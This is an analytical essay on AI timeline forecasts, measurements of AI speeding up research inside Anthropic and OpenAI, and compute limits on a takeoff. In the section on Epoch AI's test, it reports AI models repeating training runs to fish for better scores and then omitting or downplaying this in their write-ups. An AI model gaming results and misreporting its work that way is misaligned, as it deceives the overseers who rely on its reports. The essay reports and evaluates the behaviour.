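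Reporters then misreported how the team's forecasts had changed. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that several articles contained substantial errors, including one in the *Guardian* headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The changes were easy to confuse because the team also kept changing the milestone it was forecasting.

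An Automated Coder (AC) exists once a lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The "superhuman coder" in the original forecast is similar but somewhat stronger. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is stronger still, because a lab would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The table gives median dates except in the last row.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
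|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| January 2026 | AC: late 2029 | AC: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | AC: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC: November 2027 | AC: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR: likely in 2027 | SAR: likely in 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Forecasts in the rest of the field shifted similarly. Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines spread after OpenAI's first reasoning models and then became less popular in the second half of 2025.

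In April 2026 the team cited new data on time horizons, which they now thought were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years, but he lowered that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The team also gave a little weight to current lab researchers who kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research was coming even sooner, though it pointed out that many other researchers disagreed.

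The August forecast relied most on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a lab's programmers. In the simplest form of the method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. He then used a fuller model in which AI speeds up its own development, and his final median was six months earlier.

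The team was pleased that coding uplift, time horizons and revenue all led to similar dates. They also admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that suited their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before choosing his inputs.

The team also admitted in August that it had not until then settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, an admission that helps its critics. Its documents implied that they did, but some of the authors had been assuming they did not. The team now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically possible. That makes the forecasts clearer, but a reader who wants to know when these systems will arrive must also estimate what governments and courts will do.

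Less than three months later, the team made its largest change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a SAR in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate of Anthropic's current rate of progress, from which they inferred that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

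A single surprise at those odds could be bad luck, or the inferred speedup could be too high. But the team treats the result as a failure of its model and has published possible explanations. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people who revised their forecasts that month were making up for not listening earlier to what OpenAI and Anthropic said about their own progress.

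The November forecast also bears on the old timelines model, whose median for a superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland had preferred 2030 because he didn't fully trust the model, and in August he still thought 2030 was more accurate. If a SAR arrives in 2027, both dates will have been too late, even though titotal criticised the model for its steep curve. That wouldn't show that the curve was sound, since a badly justified model can land near the right date by accident.

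Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but Kokotajlo's date moved about two years earlier between January and August, and then the team was surprised again. Lifland's August forecast was too uncertain for a single date to be a reliable guide. He gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### Aschenbrenner's dated claims

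Aschenbrenner made fewer precise predictions and has not published regular updates to them. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rated eight of his claims as of mid-2026. It judged three to be on track, one wrong, two open, and two too early to judge. The grader runs a website that tracks these verdicts and disclosed that Claude had helped substantially with the research and drafting.

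Aschenbrenner's best forecast was about spending on AI infrastructure, where companies have invested even more than he projected. The grader also thinks effective compute has grown at about the rate he gave, and that models have outpaced college graduates at many kinds of office work, as he predicted for 2025 or 2026.

Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026 is harder to judge. In *How did Leo do* (March 2026), Jamie Harris called it Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because the best figure was then $60 billion. A commenter replied that missing by less than a factor of two, with months to go, wasn't so bad. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, so Aschenbrenner was nearly right if he meant the whole industry, but too optimistic if he meant a single AI lab.

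The scorecard's one "wrong" is for Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source models would fade as American labs kept their best methods secret. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the leading closed ones and far cheaper. A commenter objected that a lead of several months could still matter in an arms race, and the grader accepted that the margin was not huge. The error matters because much of Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the labs assumes that secrecy can preserve a long lead. One might expect this mistake from someone who had worked inside a lab, but plenty of people outside the labs made it too.

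Leopold Aschenbrenner's central claim, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", has another year to run. He defined AGI partly as models doing the work of an AI researcher. In mid-2026 a grader left the claim open because nobody had shown an AI completing a whole research project unaided. The claim looks stronger now, because AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If AGI does not arrive by 2027, that would not refute him, because he claimed only that it was plausible.

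### Insiders, experts and superforecasters compared

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of actual AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

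Most forecasters were far off about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on this question in December 2024, and their median answer was about 2054. The expert panel that Murphy and colleagues ran in 2025 was more optimistic, with a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

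Todd was more bullish than most forecasters but still underestimated progress on other tests. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would continue, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older, slower one.

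Other outsiders who follow AI closely had the same experience. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast about time horizons that already looked clearly too cautious by early March. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one new coding model after another beating expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters expected more from AI in the spring of 2026 than they had nine months earlier.

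Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though it was meant as an aggressive case and events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. But neither its ranking nor the good record of company leaders shows that working at a lab makes people better forecasters.

Nearly all of Todd's questions depend on how fast AI improved. Because it improved very fast, anyone who expected fast progress did well on most of them, whatever their reasons. If progress had been slow for a few years, the superforecasters would have looked like the better forecasters. Company leaders also have advantages over former employees, because they see unreleased models and can spend money to help make their predictions come true.

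Leaders' predictions are often vague as well, which makes "slightly too optimistic" partly a matter of interpretation. Elon Musk forecast AGI by the end of 2026, and even the AI Futures Project now expects a SAR only in 2027. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what that would mean in practice, and considered it unlikely to come true. Readers will be able to compare the lab's forecast with the outsider's within months.

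Former insiders disagree with each other. Kokotajlo and Karpathy both worked at OpenAI for years, but if Kokotajlo's forecast is right, Karpathy's forecast that AGI is a decade away will be badly wrong.

Kokotajlo and Lifland offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they have worked from the same evidence for more than a year and only Kokotajlo has worked at a lab. His median for an Automated Coder was more than two years earlier than Lifland's in both January and August, and the November evidence favoured Kokotajlo. But he had expected fast progress before he joined OpenAI, so the gap may have nothing to do with his job. He had also made his August forecast more cautious out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague on *Plan A*, which probably made it worse. The Anthropic staff surveys suggested that coding uplift was doubling about every three and a half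 months, but he settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the doubling was slower.

With so few people, a difference in temperament can be mistaken for an effect of working at a lab. A better test would compare many applicants who narrowly got a job at a lab with many who narrowly missed one. Both groups would answer the same forecasting questions before they applied and for several years afterwards. If those hired forecast no better than those rejected, having worked at a lab would be little reason to give someone's forecasts of how fast AI will improve extra trust.

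## Measurements of AI speeding up research inside the companies

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both rest most of their case on the claim that AI will sharply speed up a lab's own research. Without that speedup, most of *AI 2027* can't happen, including OpenBrain's growing lead over its rivals and its safety team's worries about Agent-4. Experience at a lab should help an author judge this claim more than any other, because the research happens out of public view. Until 2026, readers mostly had to take an author's word for it. Measurements now exist, but the companies control how much of the evidence the public sees.

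### Why researchers' impressions are a poor guide

People who use AI can misjudge whether it speeds up their work, so asking them is the easiest way to measure the effect but can be misleading. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers who were working on their own projects, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, according to the summary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

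METR (2025) also had an AI agent do a few of the same tasks by itself. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. The developers probably spent some of their lost time checking and repairing code that looked finished.

The finding of a slowdown is out of date, since the trial used tools from early 2025. When METR repeated the experiment late that year, developers who had returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, with wide margins of error. These figures are probably too low, because developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing they might be randomly assigned to work without AI. METR (2026) found that they held back tasks on which AI would have helped a lot. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could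 finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand.

The first trial is still a reason to doubt surveys of lab staff, because better tools don't make people better at judging their own speed. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 report on the risks from its models. METR (2026) reviewed the part about automated research and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

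In March, the median respondent to Anthropic's survey said AI made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who did four hours of work every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

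Counting code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but it can overstate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how large the real gain might be. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else. In the standard economic formula for this, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

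AI also writes longer code. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and assuming AI helps less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about two. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long-running agents, which is handy but does little for research.

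### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence METR could publish in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is mainly about how fast Anthropic's models improved, which depends much less on how staff feel or how much code they produce.

METR's team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but had free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the data also covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those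 models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the improvement were as little as 1.3 times as fast or as much as 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and answers that someone can check. Models could be improving more slowly at messier work.

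The main public measurement behind this conclusion is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the recent rise isn't real and the speedup is smaller than 1.9. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a worse guide to real ability, and 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

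METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, when progress first sped up. The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9. Test scores can show that progress sped up, but estimating AI's share requires a judgement about what Anthropic would have achieved without its own models.

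### How a doubled pace became 1.7

Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much of the speedup came from AI, because that part drives the feedback loop in a takeoff. They combined METR's two figures, a doubled pace and an 80% share of the speedup due to AI, and estimated that AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one.

There are two simple ways to take 80% of a doubling. The first counts 80% of the extra speed, which gives 1.8. The second treats the causes as multiplying each other, which makes more sense if AI helps researchers get more out of new staff and equipment. AI then contributes a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.15, which multiply to 2. The published 1.7 fits the second method.

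The table applies the second method to other figures in METR's assessment. The last column shows the results if AI accounts for only half of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Basis | AI's contribution at 80% | AI's contribution at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | Test scores, all developers included | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | METR's main estimate | 1.7 | 1.4 |
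| 3 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Lifland and colleagues say that a 1.7-fold pace is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That lead depends on how one compares the two measures, because the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms. The scenario's rule of thumb is that algorithms and compute each provide half of progress, so an overall pace of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI. In the story, the multiplier passes that level shortly before January 2027, when it reaches 3. By this simple conversion, Anthropic was about level with OpenBrain in the autumn of 2026.

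Algorithms may account for less than half of progress. A given overall speedup would then require a higher multiplier, which the story reaches later. If algorithms accounted for a third, the multiplier would have to be 3.1, which would put Anthropic a couple of months ahead of the story. The team must have used a different conversion to get five months, perhaps the one in its newer forecasting model. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters more than the choice of conversion. If algorithms account for half of progress, the low end of METR's range matches the story's early 2026 and the high end matches its March 2027.

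Even keeping level with the story is notable, since events had lagged behind it in 2025. The original story was also more accurate on this point than the model the team was using in August 2026.

### Why the staff must be sped up by much more

A 1.7-fold pace of progress is a much bigger effect than a 1.7-fold labour uplift, which means AI making a lab's staff 1.7 times as productive. Staff need compute to test their ideas, so research speeds up by less than their productivity does. Better models also come from training with more compute as well as from better algorithms, and AI researchers do not directly speed up the growth in compute.

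If labour and experiment compute matter equally to the search for better algorithms, a labour uplift of 1.7 makes algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1.7). If algorithms account for half of progress, the models improve only about 15% faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the same steps in reverse. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast for AI to double the pace of overall progress. She widens that range to between two and three times because nobody knows exactly how large the speedup is or how much of it is due to AI. Squaring these numbers gives a labour uplift of roughly four to nine times. If overall progress is 1.7 times as fast, the equal-shares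 version gives an uplift of almost six times.

Cotra thinks the current uplift must be higher still. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so staff need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. Her rough guess is a factor of about ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people spend time coordinating and get in each other's way.

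Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's guess of ten. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's first trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten. Kwa's estimate for the spring was 2.5, but he counted only AI's help with code. If Cotra and Kwa are both right, either the uplift roughly quadrupled in about half a year or AI began to help a great deal with work other than coding.

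The formula also assumes that researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder about each experiment. If they can't, even an enormous labour uplift would not double the pace, and something else would have to explain Anthropic's progress.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster.

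That reason is plausible, because anyone who knew exactly where AI saves Anthropic the most time would know what to copy. But outsiders can check only part of what the 1.7 is based on. They can examine the AECI figures and argue over whether 1.4 or 1.9 is the better estimate. As Cotra points out, though, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so readers have to take on trust the claim that AI deserves credit for 80% of the acceleration.

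The missing evidence might not settle the question even if Anthropic released it. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

METR and former employees with confidentiality agreements ask readers for similar trust, but METR has a better claim to it. Several people looked at the evidence together within the past few months, and they published a table of what they could and could not discuss.

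METR is not a complete outsider, however. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to do alignment research at OpenAI, so its evaluators might share some of the assumptions that critics attribute to Kokotajlo. METR also needs the companies' permission to do this kind of work again, which could give it a reason to be polite to Anthropic, but it isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower its estimate.

METR's independence has grown over the past few months. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, summarised in September (METR, 2026), relied mainly on information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*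 that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic redacted the November assessment much more heavily, but METR also had much more information to reveal.

### Anthropic's public and private estimates

In August, before METR had finished its work, Anthropic gave its own estimate in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the automation of AI research among other dangers. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic publicly concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less sure of this because models had begun to do so well on its most concrete tests that the scores no longer showed further improvement.

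METR read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

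The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. As Cotra describes the current policy, Anthropic crosses it when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if the automation of research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

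By November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, reading METR's assessment, thought it already had.

Anthropic's public wording made the acceleration sound smaller than its private analysis did. Critics of former insiders usually suspect labs of exaggerating how powerful their technology is, since looking fast helps attract investors. But a lab that has set itself a limit also has a reason to make its progress look slow enough to stay within it. Someone who treated all of Anthropic's statements as advertising would have assumed the acceleration was smaller than stated, when the private analysis suggested it was larger.

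### OpenAI's figures and AI that works alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how much staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, and what the research produces. In October, agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports the October figure. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

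The 46% figure covers only the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all tasks of that length. They presumably keep some of the hardest ones for themselves. If they now delegate harder tasks than they did in March, the rise from 23% understates how much the agents improved.

OpenAI also counts how much work its agents do. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September the company said its agents did about three days' work for each day a human researcher worked. By November, its figure was 5.7 days. Neither number measures labour uplift, because agents might spend five days on experiments that a good researcher would have rejected in ten minutes, which would raise the count without speeding up progress towards a better model.

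Two studies by outsiders tested whether AI agents could do research without people, and the agents did poorly in both. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, so that no model could have seen the answers. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both of the agents' papers outright. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same way.

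In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar test at Epoch AI. They asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor. For comparison, they used a method from a recent paper, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains from breaking the rules. Claude Fable 5's method did not help at all.

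Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A lab that used such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would take up some of the time they saved.

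Newer models had probably seen the paper during training but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly. The models therefore also struggled to carry out a known idea, even though Kirgis and colleagues had found the engineering to be the easy part.

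Three research questions are a small sample, and the agents had no person to tell them when they were on the wrong track. These results are all compatible with METR's. An AI that can't choose a good research question may still double a lab's pace if people choose the questions and the AI runs the experiments. *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November, describes roughly this division of labour. Agents write code and run experiments, and in some projects test their own ideas, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

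The studies make a very high labour uplift harder to believe. If AI did all of a researcher's coding instantly but sped up nothing else, someone who used to spend half the day coding would get twice as much done. For a tenfold uplift on the same mix of work, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up must have taken no more than a tenth of the day, and judging ideas and deciding what to try next surely took longer than that.

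Researchers could get past this limit by changing how they work, for example by running 50 small experiments instead of thinking hard and running two. Anthropic's best internal models may also be better at research than the ones outsiders tested. If neither is true, the uplift is probably well below ten, and either AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR guessed or labour matters more to progress than it does in Cotra's formula.

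The distinction matters for *AI 2027* because the story needs both kinds of ability. In March 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving four times as fast, while people still supply much of the judgement. The explosion comes later, after AIs have become better than people at choosing what to try. METR's assessment supports the earlier part of the story. Results from Owen and Bye and from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents had not reached the later part by mid-2026, and the story doesn't claim that they had. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although compute may become one.

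### What is left for a former insider to know

The measurements support a claim central to long works by former OpenAI employees. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that AI would be substantially speeding up a leading lab's research by late 2026, and the best available evidence indicates that it is. Even if Kokotajlo picked up the idea at OpenAI, people who dismissed it as a sales pitch were wrong about the speedup.

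But his time at OpenAI did little to establish it. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision. Several of the supporting calculations by Lifland and colleagues also start from numbers that others supplied, and anyone could have made them. One extends a chart of how productive staff say AI makes them, and another extends a graph Anthropic had shared of how much of its research work it has automated.

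Inside knowledge still matters a great deal, since METR got its findings by working inside Anthropic and interviewing people there. But that knowledge now depends on current access, which employees lose when they leave. METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, a month before Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner left OpenAI, so the whole acceleration happened after their time there. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic only in September 2026, might be able to say whether METR's 80% seems right, but Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner can only read the redacted version, like everyone else.

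## Whether computing power and physical production would slow a takeoff

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further over the next year. A takeoff needs the speedup to go on for much longer than a year, and critics doubt that it can. They say that Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner worked among people who write software and so underrate how much progress also depends on chips, electricity, factories, robots and large experiments that take weeks to run.

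This objection combines two limits that can hold separately. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguishes them in his Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. A shortage of compute could stop AI from getting smarter. Slow factory construction and regulation could stop a very smart AI from changing the economy. If both limits are strong, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy (including chip factories), uses the new chips to get smarter still, and takes off over decades. *AI 2027* disputes the first limit. Alexander argues that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips.

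### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, assumes that OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and never trains a later model with more compute, so all further progress has to come from better software. It then estimates how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI, and how much AI would speed them up.

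| Milestone | Speedup of algorithmic research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

More than a century of human research therefore fits into 13 months. The authors are much less sure of this than the median dates suggest. Their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

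In the forecast, a superhuman coder is an AI that codes as well as a lab's best engineer, works 30 times as fast, and runs as 30 copies for every researcher at the lab. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research only fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next.

The fivefold gain comes mostly from using the same chips better. A team that normally has a fifth of a lab's chips might work only 1.5 times as fast if it got all of them today, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could work about five times as fast. The AI could also design smaller experiments, catch bugs before a run starts, and stop a run once the answer is clear. The authors multiply their guesses for these gains, subtract a little because copies of one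 AI share the same blind spots, and get 5.8, which they lower to 5.

The same method gives a speedup of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they reject because it "feels too high". They acknowledge that this result should also reduce confidence in the figure of 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their estimate on surveys. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers at leading labs, who need more compute, would work at 40% of their usual speed with a tenth of it and about 22% with a thirtieth. A worker who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking, so research would go 30 times 22%, or about seven times, as fast. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every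 worker as good as the lab's best, then reduce the result to 26 to account for shared blind spots. A separate estimate from Forethought's interviews with five lab researchers gives 24, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on research going 25 times as fast.

The speedups of 250 and 2,000 depend on estimates from eight of the authors' friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The authors asked them how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, or 3.25 times if people only got better at choosing and interpreting experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, and 3.25 squared is about ten, so the speedup rises from 25 to 250.

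An outsider would have found it harder to collect those answers. But the friends were comparing colleagues they knew, and the forecast extends their comparison to machines far better than any of those colleagues.

Another objection, based on Amdahl's law, is that the tasks AI can't speed up limit the overall pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI with better judgement would need fewer experiments. If it learned from ten experiments what people learn from a hundred, research could go ten times as fast even if each experiment took as long as before. This is correct, but it depends on judgement that AI agents lacked in 2026 tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

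The authors considered limited compute and judged it a weak limit. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch judged it somewhat stronger. They estimated that going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take about half a year, and three of them estimated a year for the next step. The authors' medians for the two steps add up to eight months. The forecasters' takeoff is slower but still fast, so people who haven't worked at OpenAI can also find a fast takeoff plausible, although these forecasters were answering questions the authors had framed.

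In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the original forecast with its *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had, largely because the team now expected less speedup from AI before that point.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe a process with two inputs by a formula like this one, in which L is research labour and K is the compute available for experiments:

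output = (0.5 × L^r + 0.5 × K^r)^(1/r)

Both inputs, compute and labour, equal 1 today, so output is also 1. The number r measures how easily one input can replace the other. When r is 1, a lab can replace lost compute with extra labour at a fixed rate. As r falls, replacing compute gets harder, and when r is very negative, extra labour adds almost nothing to output without extra compute.

Suppose AI gives a lab 100 times as much labour while its compute stays the same. If r is −1, output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2. If r is 0.5, output is (0.5 × √100 + 0.5)², or about 30. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but as r approaches 0, output approaches √(L × K), which is 10.

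| r | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | about 2 | 2 |
| −0.1 | about 8 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | about 30 | no limit |

The row for −0.1 shows that it matters how severe the compute bottleneck is, not just whether there is one. Any negative r puts a ceiling on research, but a ceiling of 2 would rule out the later parts of *AI 2027*, while a ceiling of 1,000 would hardly affect the plot.

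The square-root rule behind Cotra's estimates of labour uplift is the case where r is 0. Before adjusting for worker quality, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 900 times the labour (30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast) speeds up research 21 times, which implies a similar r of about −0.06. The five lab researchers in Forethought's interviews considered the same 900-fold increase. They typically answered that overall progress would be five times as fast, which implies a speedup of about tenfold for algorithms and an r of about −0.2. At that r, the algorithmic speedup could not exceed 32 times, however much labour was added.

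On this measure, the lab researchers gave more weight to compute limits than *AI 2027* does, but five answers to a hypothetical question can't establish the value of r.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the value from what labs had bought. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute prices and compute use.

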